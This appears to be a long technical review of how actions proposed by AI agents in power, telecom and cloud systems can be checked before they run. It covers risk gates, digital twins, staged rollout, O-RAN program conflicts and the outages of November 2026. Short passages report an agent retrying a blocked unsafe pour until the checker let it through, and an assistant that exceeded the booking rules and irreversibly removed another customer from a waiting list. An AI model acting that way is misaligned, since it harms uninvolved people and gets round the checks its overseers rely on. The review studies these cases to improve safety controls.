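|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

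The check made all four models safer on digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. When the agents could decide whether to ask for a prediction, safety on digital tasks fell for two models and rose for the other two. The strict check used about 6.3 times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model processes, on digital tasks and 3.15 times as many on household tasks.

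In a separate test on recorded runs, Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict risks up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three ahead in household tasks. Several models missed many more of the risky actions when predicting beyond the next action. Overall accuracy could hide these misses. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95 percent accurate but misses every risk. Missing later risks is a serious weakness in predicting cascades, because the worst harm may come several steps after the action.

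Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to test whether the agents used their content. With Qwen, replacing the explanation of each risk with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6, but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The safety score with no prediction was 76.8. The altered predictions still included the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the safety gain did not require the explanation but may have depended on that judgement.

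Reversing the judgement as well gave a safety score of 90.1, but the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that completes little has few chances to break a safety rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of useful work. The effects also varied by model. With Gemini, irrelevant explanations lowered both safety and completion.

Replacing the predictions with results from running the action in a sandbox did not prevent later violations either. The sandbox tested one action at a time, and the agent could still commit a violation afterwards. In one household task that used ordinary predictions, the predictor blocked an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and returned an instruction to switch the strip off first, but the strip had no switch the agent could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave the action a lower risk score and allowed it, although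 the strip was still live.

### Comparing simulators with language models

A physical simulator produces the same output each time it runs with the same inputs, and engineers can trace a wrong output to a missing equation or a bad record. Rafy could measure exactly how much harm a 20 percent error in line ratings caused. It's harder to find out why a language model classified a live power strip as safe, or to predict whether it will repeat the mistake.

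Simulators don't always run faster than the systems they model. TwinGridShield's calculation took less than a millisecond, but OpenTwin's full simulation needed about two minutes to cover eight seconds on a small radio network. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a quick learned predictor for each action and reran the full simulation only when the twin no longer matched the network.

Language models have an advantage where no simulator exists. They can read an incident report or a maintenance note and suggest that a router may serve a substation, even if the dependency map omits the link. They can also suggest how people might react. It is probably best to have a language model propose what to test and a simulator calculate the result. If the language model predicts harm, the action could be sent to a human, but a prediction that the action is safe shouldn't override a simulator's warning.

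*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement for changes to telecom networks. Language-model agents read the purpose of a change and plan the tests, conventional tools run most of the tests on a twin of the network, and a human makes the final decision. Across eight test scenarios, Aether blocked 94 percent of faulty changes, but 36 percent of the changes it blocked were valid.

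Aether was weakest at detecting a faulty backup path, which it did only 60 percent of the time. This is worrying because a broken backup causes no trouble until something else fails.

Auge and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, also used a laboratory network of 25 routers to recreate two past failures at a large internet provider. In one, routes passed back and forth between two parts of the network and created loops. In the other, half of the traffic for some addresses went to a router that could not deliver it. Aether rejected the faulty change every time, in about six minutes per run. Most of its false alarms came from an agent that wrote faulty database queries or misread the results, while the conventional tools were more reliable. This supports leaving the calculations to a simulator.

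### How many layers the tests covered

None of these tests included more than one infrastructure layer. GuardedAct's twin represented one cloud application. TwinGridShield and Xia each modelled an electricity network, and Xia left simulation of the communication network for future work. OpenTwin covered a mobile radio network, and Aether covered the network of one internet provider. Zhao and colleagues used office and household tasks, which contained no infrastructure network.

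Aether came closest, with a scenario in which a provider moves a link and the test checks both the routes and whether traffic still arrives quickly enough. These are different layers of a network, but they belong to one company and one kind of infrastructure, so the test could not have shown whether moving the link would affect a substation.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a wider twin that combines a data centre's computers, power supply, cooling and optical links. In its example, moving a computing job to a new site adds heat there, which could overload a cooling circuit and slow down a whole rack of machines. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives equations for choosing a job's location and network route together, within limits on power, water and delay. The move itself also loads the network, which a check of power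 and cooling alone would miss. By the second paper's formula, transferring 500 gigabytes over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 8 × 500 / 100 = 40 seconds.

Researchers could also adapt existing joint simulators. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* uses a model of power equipment, communication equipment and the components that connect them. So far it simulates the effects of outages, but engineers could enter an agent's proposed action as the first failure. For the router restart, they would also need to calculate power flows, as Korkali and colleagues did for the Polish grid. The engineers could then disable one communication node, test the loss of each nearby line and count the overloads that the control centre could no longer relieve.

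## Deciding whether the action may run

Deciding whether an action should run requires a judgment about acceptable risk as well as a forecast. Suppose a joint simulator predicts that a router restart will almost certainly be harmless but has a small chance of leaving a city without power. The company still has to decide whether to accept that risk, considering both the probability and the size of the possible harm.

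For example, action A fails 5 percent of the time and costs 1 unit when it does. Action B fails only 0.1 percent of the time but costs 1,000 units. Multiplying probability by cost gives the *expected loss*, the average loss over many runs:

A: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

B: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

B fails 50 times less often, but its expected loss is 20 times greater. A gate based mainly on past success, as Rogers's risk score was, would rank B higher.

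The company's records may not show the problem. After 500 runs, there is a 61 percent chance that B has never failed, in which case the recorded average loss is zero. If B has failed once, the recorded average is 2 units, twice the true value, and further failures raise it more.

### Heavy-tailed blackout sizes

The cost of a failure also varies, and for blackouts it varies enormously. Their sizes have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve or an exponential curve would predict. Researchers often describe the tail with a power law, in which the frequency of blackouts of size *x* is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects these published estimates of α:

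| Region | Energy not supplied | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.3–2.0 | 2.0 |
| Europe | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 1.6 | – |
| China | 1.8 | – |
| Norway | – | 1.7 |

The share of blackouts larger than *x* falls as x^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.7, blackouts larger than 10*x* are about a fifth as common as those larger than *x* (10^0.7 ≈ 5). If one blackout in ten exceeds 100 MW, about one in 50 exceeds 1,000 MW. If blackout sizes followed an exponential curve instead, one in ten billion would exceed 1,000 MW.

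When α is 2 or less, the average keeps growing as the record gets longer. With α = 1.7, a record ten times as long typically contains a largest blackout about 27 times as large, which makes the average about 2.7 times as high. A real grid can't lose more than its total demand, so the growth eventually stops, but a few years of data may be far too little to reach that point.

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* concludes from North American records that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. The exponent it reports is equivalent to 2.0 in the table. With that exponent, every tenfold range of sizes would carry an equal share of the risk if cost were proportional to size, so the conclusion holds only if cost rises faster than size. This is plausible because a large blackout can also stop phones and water pumps.

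*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) finds a lighter tail. In its count of customers affected by US blackouts, the tail has a finite average and resembles that of city sizes. The paper argues that blackout sizes are heavy-tailed because city sizes are. If so, a company could estimate its largest possible loss from the number of people its network serves, even if it has no disaster on record.

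### Four decision rules

An expected-loss rule approves an action if its benefit exceeds its expected loss. If B brings a benefit of 3 units, the rule approves it. But if B's true failure rate is 0.4 percent, its expected loss is 4 units and the approval is a mistake. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence would take about 750 runs without a failure, all under similar conditions.

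A cap on the worst credible loss avoids this problem. With a cap of 500 units, the gate blocks B whatever its probability of failure. However, "credible" is hard to define, because almost any change to a core router could bring down the whole network through some unlikely chain of events. One workable definition, based on the N-1 rule, assumes that one other major component fails while the action is running. For the router restart, that would include the loss of line A.

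A margin rule requires the system to stay a set distance from its known limits, to allow for mistakes in the records, such as a line rating that is too high. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites work suggesting that blackout sizes follow a power law when a grid reaches a critical level of loading, which is a reason to stay well below that level. But moving away from one limit can bring the system closer to another, as in Spain, where lightly loaded lines helped push the voltage too high.

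The remaining rule is that someone must be able to undo the action, and undoing it must also undo the harm. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this, a small harm to someone who had nothing to do with the task.

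Being able to undo an action protects only the components that can last until staff have undone it. If staff need ten minutes to notice a problem and five to undo the action, a component must last at least 15 minutes without the service it has lost. The router would last that long because it has a battery, but the substation's remote controls would not.

These rules work best together. A gate can reject any action that exceeds the cap, leaves too little margin or cannot be reversed, then use expected loss to choose among the rest.

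### A gate with three separate risk scores

A gate published in July 2026 works much like this. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, give each proposed repair three scores between 0 and 1:

risk = [blast radius, 1 − reversibility, uncertainty]

The blast radius is the estimated share of services the repair would disturb. Reversibility is the predicted chance of undoing the repair within a time limit. Uncertainty measures how much five separately trained predictors differ on the outcome. The gate rejects a repair if any score fails its threshold, so a good score can't make up for a bad one. It then picks the most promising remaining repair and decides whether to run it or refer it to a human.

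In one case, a network fault cut off the payment service of a ticket-booking application. The standard repair was a restart, which risked corrupting payments in progress and disturbing six other services. The restart scored [0.52, 0.59, 0.38], and the gate rejected it because its reversibility score of 0.59 was above the threshold of 0.55. A gate that compared the average of the three scores, 0.50, with the same threshold would have approved the restart. The repair used instead was to close the service's connections gradually. It scored [0.21, 0.12, 0.31], and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

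Dai and colleagues tested the gate on this application, which has 41 services, using 1,664 simulated incidents for training and testing. They call a repair a *false remediation* if it fails or makes things worse.

| Version | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of repairs | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
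| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| No risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

Much of the improvement may come from asking humans more often. From its definition, the false-remediation rate seems to cover all decisions, including those sent to humans. If so, about 18 percent of the repairs the full system ran on its own were false remediations, almost the same share as with the fixed list.

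In a fairer comparison, several methods were adjusted to send about 34 percent of decisions to humans. The full system had a false-remediation rate of 11.4 percent, compared with 13.8 and 14.5 percent for two methods with a single overall risk budget. This supports keeping the scores separate, though the comparison did not include the version with one combined score.

The system also exceeded the 10 percent limit that Dai and colleagues had set on false remediations. When they tightened the limit to 5 percent, the false remediation rate fell to 7.8 percent and the system sent 48.2 percent of decisions to humans.

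The gate sends fewer decisions to humans when staff are busy. At a staff load of 0.8, it sent 2.8 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for a version with a fixed threshold. This reduces interruptions in normal work but could be dangerous in a cascade, when staff are busiest and mistakes do the most harm.

Like GuardedAct, the gate can miss slow failures because its training data recorded only disturbances within 60 seconds of a repair. The uncertainty score may not reveal a missing dependency either. If no training record includes the substation, the five predictors can all classify the restart as safe.

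### Running an action in stages

A company can run even an approved action gradually. In *staged execution*, it changes a small part of the system, waits, checks for harm and continues only if it finds none.

The first step should be small but similar to the later ones. At Optus, earlier upgrades of the same type of firewall gave no warning because they left out the step that later cut off emergency calls.

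The wait after each step should be long enough for a failure in the slowest dependency to appear. If an action might cut the mains power to a mobile mast with a four-hour battery, the company would have to wait more than four hours after each step. With 40 steps, that would take about a week, so it's often better to watch for an early sign of trouble. A falling battery charge would show within minutes that the mast had lost mains power.

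Signals to stop should come from other layers as well as the one being changed. During a router upgrade, these could include the status of a substation's control link and the number of emergency calls in each region. A signal should pause the work automatically, because engineers at Optus and Nokia saw alerts and carried on. The grid company only needs to send the telecom company a message to stop, without sharing its whole network model.

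The method for undoing a change must not depend on the system being changed. Some routers can restore their previous configuration automatically unless an engineer confirms the change within a set time, so a bad change can't lock the engineer out permanently. But this would not restart other routers that had already crashed. The company should also test the method by undoing the first step on purpose, before a mistake affects more of the system.

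### When one stage passes and the next fails

Several successful stages don't guarantee that the next one is safe. Suppose a telecom company retires old routers in stages, each of which removes 5 percent of the original network. The network and a power grid depend on each other completely, as in the percolation model, and each has an average of four links per node. The same equations as before give these results:

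| Routers left after the stage | Working share of both networks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | – |
| 75% | 64% | −7 points |
| 70% | 56% | −8 points |
| 65% | 46% | −10 points |
| 60% | 0% | −46 points |

A rule that stopped the work after a loss of more than 12 points would allow every stage up to 65 percent, and the next stage would destroy both networks. The slowly growing losses give some warning, but they don't show how close the collapse is. Before each stage, the company should simulate that stage and the next one or two. If any of them would cause a collapse, it should stop while it still has some margin.

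Overload can produce a similar jump. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) simulated overloads in networks that met N-1 conditions. In well-connected networks, blackout sizes formed two separate groups, and many networks broke up completely. A staged change in such a network might never cause the medium-sized failure that would warn engineers to stop. The power laws in real blackout records suggest that medium-sized failures do occur, but one may not come before a large failure.

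### Forecasting cascades or limiting the damage

Researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into forecasting cascades or into limiting their damage. Work on simulation gates assumes that forecasts are good enough to screen actions. Others doubt this and prefer containment. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions and few connections, its actions can be undone, and important steps need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

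A gate needs to predict whether switching off line A now would overload line B. This depends mainly on physics and current measurements, and engineers can check such predictions against thousands of ordinary switching operations, without waiting for a blackout. It is easier than predicting how often large blackouts will happen, because heavy tails are a strong reason to distrust those forecasts.

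The evidence for forecasting is strongest when the mechanism is known and the records are correct. Aether and the relay check by Albustami and Taha did well under those conditions. The evidence is much weaker for the worst cascades, most of which Roy and Hylviu's predictor missed, and for inaccurate records, which led to errors in TwinGridShield.

Containment can work even when nobody has predicted the cause of a failure. Examples are the overload limit that Rogers's core routers lacked and tighter permissions for AI agents. But containment can spread harm, as AT&T's protect mode and Facebook's name-server rule did. Human approval also gives weak protection if the reviewer is short of time or sees the same wrong data as the agent.

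When an action could do very large harm, there is a stronger case for putting containment before forecasting. Engineers can test a barrier by triggering it on purpose, but they may never see enough large cascades to confirm that a forecast catches them. Forecasts are still needed to reject clearly dangerous actions and to check how each barrier would affect other layers. A trial that gave each approach the same budget would be better evidence, but none of the experiments by Cai, Dai, Rafy or their colleagues made that comparison.

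### What official guidance and law require

Official texts now recommend many of these measures, but neither the two main guidance documents on AI agents and industrial control nor the EU's AI Act calls for operators to analyse their systems together.

In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend that organisations classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where mistakes would do serious harm. They give system resets as an example of an action that needs approval, so the router restart would probably go to a human, though that person might see only the telecom company's data.

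The guidance also says that analyzing components separately is not enough. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions among people, software and equipment. The guidance applies this method to the agent's own architecture, though engineers could extend it to another company's systems. An appendix advises owners to understand the external effects that a component may trigger, which is the closest the guidance comes to a joint check. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again warned that agents could cause cascading failures across interconnected systems.

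CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies wrote it, including Germany's and the Netherlands'. It advises operators to test AI away from live systems, limit its active control of equipment without a human involved, and keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. It also warns that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

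The AI Act is binding, but its main duties for critical infrastructure don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's telecom regulator AKOS, confirms the new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used in critical infrastructure.

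According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, this category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system falls into it only if it is intended to be used as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as automation or better performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

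In May 2026, before the amendment became law, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classified as high-risk, for example, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. The draft excluded a system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid when other systems handle the core safety functions.

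The router agent is harder to classify. Its purpose is routine maintenance, which suggests the strict rules don't apply. But if a bad restart could stop the grid company from preventing a blackout, the agent's failure might endanger health and safety. The telecom company may need to know about the substation before it can tell which rules apply to its agent, and the Act doesn't require the two companies to work this out together.

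## Checking many actions together

Suppose two cloud services are short of capacity, and each one's agent proposes to move 30 units of load to the same third service, which has 50 units to spare. A gate that simulates either move alone will approve it, because 30 is less than 50. If both moves run, the third service receives 60 units, 10 more than it can take.

Each simulation can be accurate on its own, but the two are wrong in combination because both start from the same measurement, taken before either move had any effect. If the gate had waited for one move to finish, it would have measured only 20 units to spare and blocked the other. The risk is greatest for actions that people schedule hours ahead or that take effect slowly.

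Twenty pending actions can combine in more than a million ways, but if their effects add up, a gate can keep a running total instead of simulating every combination. A running total doesn't work for other joint effects, such as when each action removes something the other relies on. Suppose the grid company's agent wants to switch off line A for maintenance. Demand is low, and the control room can cut it further through the substation if line B comes close to its limit. The telecom company's agent wants to restart the router, which is acceptable while all three lines are working. But the restart would interrupt the control room's link to the substation, and switching off line A would leave only two lines working.

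### Three kinds of conflict in open radio networks

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in mobile networks. An *open radio access network* (O-RAN) lets an operator install control programs from different companies on the system that runs its masts. Programs called xApps adjust settings such as transmit power at intervals of 10 milliseconds to one second. Slower programs, called rApps, set the policies that xApps carry out. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors typically design, train and test xApps in isolation. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that sets the standards, recognises three kinds of conflict between xApps.

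In a *direct conflict*, two programs set the same parameter to different values. For example, an energy-saving program might lower a cell's transmit power while a coverage program raises it (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026, *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*).

In an *indirect conflict*, the programs control different parameters that affect the same measure of performance. For example, one program may change the tilt of an antenna to improve coverage, but this may also increase the number of dropped calls, which another program is trying to reduce (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026, *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*).

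An *implicit conflict* arises through a connection that nobody has recorded. Suppose a load-balancing program moves users out of a crowded cell into its neighbours. An energy-saving program, which has no information about the move, reduces the power in those neighbours. The users then get a weak signal, and more of their handovers between cells fail.

Wadud and colleagues complain that the official definitions make indirect and implicit conflicts hard to tell apart, and researchers do distinguish them differently. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a conflict implicit when one program's parameter changes a parameter that another program controls. Fang and colleagues use the term when each program obeys a limit alone but the two break it together. By their definition, the two moves of 30 units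 are an implicit conflict.

### Why separate tests miss joint effects

Engineers can find direct conflicts without running the programs by comparing the parameters that each one is allowed to change. If vendors also declare which performance measures their programs affect, engineers can compare those lists to find some indirect conflicts. Running the programs one at a time adds little, because an indirect or implicit conflict causes harm only when both programs are active.

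Fang and colleagues prove that more testing of this kind can't help. They split the next state of the network into parts:

next state = f₀ + f_A + f_B + f_AB + noise

Here f₀ is the outcome when both programs are replaced by simple default settings, and f_A and f_B are the effects of each program alone. The joint effect, f_AB, is zero whenever either program is at its default. Every separate test leaves one program at its default, so its result doesn't depend on f_AB. In the load example, a test with 30 units from one service gives the same result whether the third service has 50 units to spare or 500.

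The proof concerns what anyone can learn from test results alone. An engineer who knows that the limit is 50 can predict the overload by adding 30 and 30. Written limits can therefore replace some joint tests, but overloads are harder to predict when nobody has written down the limit.

### How well 2026 methods find and predict conflicts

Fang and colleagues built ZODIAC, a method that learns from separate runs of two programs and searches for conditions, such as a particular pattern of user movement, in which they might conflict. The team then ran both programs under those conditions in a simulator with three base stations and five phones. The table shows how many of the 20 highest-ranked conditions produced a conflict.

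| Conflict | ZODIAC | Best rival search method | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 91.0% | 85.5% | 11.5% |
| Indirect | 82.5% | 77.5% | 12.0% |
| Implicit | 78.0% | 71.0% | 7.5% |

In a more realistic simulator with six base stations and ten phones, 75 percent of the top 20 warnings produced a direct conflict. These are good results for a method that never sees the programs run together, though most of the gain over random search comes simply from searching systematically. The figures measure how many warnings were right, not how many conflicts the search missed. ZODIAC also needs the harm defined in advance. In the test for implicit conflicts, the definition was a cap on total transmit power, so the test covered a hidden interaction with a known limit.

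Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, predict how badly a direct conflict will affect service. Each new command replaces the previous one, so a program that sends commands more often controls the setting for more of the time. If program *i* acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is:

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/τⱼ)

An energy-saving program that acts every 2 seconds therefore gets a weight of 5/6 when paired with a competing program that acts every 10 seconds. The predictor uses these weights to combine the programs' separate records.

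The team tested the method on an emulated network with one base station and three users, using three combinations of timing. They measured the largest gap between the predicted and actual distributions, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was 0.08 to 0.17 for throughput and 0.18 to 0.28 for the amount of data waiting to be sent. The two programs' separate records of waiting data differed by only 0.13, so running the programs together apparently changed something that a weighted average can't capture. The average error was 0.03 or less, so the method looks useful for typical service but less reliable for unusual moments. The team warns that accuracy may fall when programs react strongly to each other.

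Another approach is to detect conflicts as they happen. Wadud and colleagues built a system that classifies a conflict after a performance measure breaches its target, which is too late if the failure can't be undone. The system was 3.2 times faster than fixed rules and almost perfectly accurate on artificial data with 5 to 50 xApps and in a simulation based on masts in Dublin. Speed matters because two programs can undo each other's work many times a minute. The paper cites a study in which an energy-saving program and a throughput program halved throughput once they began to oscillate.

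Almohammedi and colleagues use a digital twin to choose a compromise between two programs whose goals call for different transmit powers. Their method compares the twin's predictions with live results and, when the error grows too large, returns to the best setting already seen on the real network. When the twin was off by 10 decibels, this reduced the performance gap to the best possible setting from 11.19 to 0.55 on a scale that combines throughput and power use. The fallback works because the network has already tried that setting, which would not be true of a new kind of action.

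### Conflicts between policies and the programs that carry them out

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) added two kinds of conflict that begin with the operator's own requests. A *policy conflict* occurs when two policies share one xApp that could satisfy either but not both. *Objective incompatibility* occurs when the requests themselves clash in a way that no choice of xApps can fix, for example if one is for lower energy use and another is for a speed that the network can't reach without more power. The paper calls both "cross-layer" conflicts, although the policies and the xApps belong to one radio network.

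The system uses one language-model agent to choose xApps for each request and another to diagnose failures. In a simulation with 300 users, 17 xApps and 19 requests, it met all performance targets in 28.6 percent more cases than earlier methods. With only ten cases, that could mean nine successes instead of seven. The system also accepted more than 15 times as many new requests.

The choosing agent screens for direct and indirect conflicts before deployment. It only notes implicit and policy conflicts as risks, because it can't confirm them from descriptions of the programs. The system then deploys the combination, measures performance for 120 seconds and tries another if a target isn't met. Testing by deployment is reasonable when a mistake means two minutes of slow video, but it would be unsuitable when two actions together could disconnect a substation.

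### The outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within six days in November 2026, which led to speculation about a shared cause.

| Date | System | Cause given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect, exposed by a combination of ordinary conditions | No email for nearly a day |
| 13 November | Air traffic control | A router installation that flooded the network with messages | Thousands of cancelled flights |
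| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Delayed payments and account access |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technology problem | Fewer than 150 flights affected |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | An unspecified technical problem | Not stated |

The Microsoft failure is the clearest example of a joint effect. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. A check comparing total load with total capacity would therefore have approved the combination.

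The defect arrived in a software change that began rolling out in July and had run worldwide for more than three months. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Microsoft's laboratories had tested the change with a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. The Teams traffic arrived about 15 hours before the outage, in which more than 80 percent of the servers in a key gateway eventually stopped responding. Automatic failover overloaded the working servers by sending them the failed servers' traffic, and repeated connection attempts slowed the recovery, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. A rule against running planned maintenance while another service's traffic is on the same servers might have prevented the failure, even though nobody knew about the defect.

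Accounts of the air traffic failure still differ. Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November, a technician forced the installation through despite configuration problems caused by a flawed fibre-optic line. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) quotes him describing a "cascading event on a backup copper line" that flooded the network.

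The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made worse. The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports both accounts and the FAA's figures: about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, unstable systems at 17 of 22 regional centres, and roughly 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of them a direct result. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* reports 16,000 cancellations. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that inadequate monitoring had also contributed, according to Airways' *Duffy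 Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

The technician had a warning on the day, whether L3Harris or Bedford is right. According to L3Harris, two steps of one upgrade combined badly, in which case checking the router alone would not have revealed the change to the circuit. If Bedford is right, the failed attempt in October was already a good reason to stop.

The technical failure at JPMorgan Chase spread less widely than it first appeared to. The bank said that other banks were slow only in transactions with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The payment service Zelle said its own network was fully working.

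### Did a rush to patch cause them?

The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that authorities had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions all happened because companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months, and administrators had less time to prepare each fix. AFP's report on the outages gave a similar explanation. If this is right, thousands of separately approved patches together created a risk that no single approval covered.

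The operators' explanations give little support to Clayton's suggestion of a rush to patch. The FAA's router was part of a long-planned replacement of copper lines. Chase named a bug but did not connect it with a security patch. Microsoft's account fits best because it involves a software change, but that change dated from July. Clayton may have had information that the companies did not publish. However, the findings released since then, in Microsoft's report and the congressional hearings, describe specific technical faults and don't mention a rush to patch.

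Others think the failures were ordinary and mostly unrelated. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said that cascading failures have happened for decades and that these had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". The security expert Bruce Schneier said that people tend to see conspiracies in coincidences.

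Outage counts can seem to support either side. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. The number of complaints depends heavily on how many people use the failed service, so one email outage can produce a record. The cluster alone is weak evidence of a shared cause, because clusters are common by chance. If major outages occur independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about one in 19 five-day periods will contain at least three, or roughly four such periods a year.

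### San Francisco, December 2025

Identical machines can also overload a shared resource without anyone approving a change. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service during the power cut.

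Asking for help is a cautious choice for one car, but when many cars in a fleet ask at once, there may be too few staff to answer them. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every ten hours. If the requests are independent, fewer than two are in progress at a time on average. But if a power cut causes 300 cars to request help within five minutes, answering them all in that time takes 60 people. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which reduces the demand for help without hiring staff for a rare event.

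### Remedies and their costs

A shared register of pending actions would list what each action changes, when it starts and ends, how much capacity it needs and what it relies on. In the load example, the gate would reserve 30 units for one move and refuse the other because only 20 would remain. The gate has to check and reserve in a single step, or two agents could still see the same 50 units as free. Listing what an action relies on matters just as much, because the grid company's entry would show that the work on line A needs remote control of the substation, which the router restart would interrupt.

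Wadud and colleagues describe a simpler version inside a radio network, where a time-stamped log records every parameter that an xApp has recently changed. The log helps explain a conflict but doesn't list upcoming changes. A register also adds delay, and reservations must expire in case an agent crashes before releasing them. If the register itself fails, the company has to choose between stopping all changes and running them unchecked.

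**Reserved capacity** needs less coordination. If each of the two services could move at most 25 units to the third, they could never overload it. But with ten services, the limit would fall to 5 units each, and 45 would stay idle whenever only one service needed extra capacity. A reserve is still worthwhile where automatic systems act too quickly to register anything, as Microsoft's failover did.

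**Spacing changes in time** makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem, and staged execution already requires a wait after each step. How much spacing delays work depends on how frequent the changes are. L3Harris (2026) said in May that it was adding 150 to 200 new network paths to the FAA's system each month. Waiting four hours after each change would allow 180 changes in a 30-day month of round-the-clock work, while waiting a day would allow 30. Delaying a security patch also gives attackers more time to use the flaw. Spacing offers little protection against a defect that stays hidden for months.

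**Varied designs** prevent one fault from stopping everything at once. A router function had caused the flood, and after the ground stop the FAA switched it off on more than 60 other routers from the same manufacturer, where the same fault could have occurred. But variety also creates new combinations to test. According to L3Harris, the flood began because two types of router were incompatible. Variety is most useful between a system and its backup, if engineers test the two together.

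### Who could run a register across companies

Inside an open radio network, the operator owns the controller that carries the xApps' commands, so the operator can keep the register. No single company owns an equivalent controller for both a telecom network and a power grid. The register would also be sensitive, because an attacker could use it to learn when each system was weakest.

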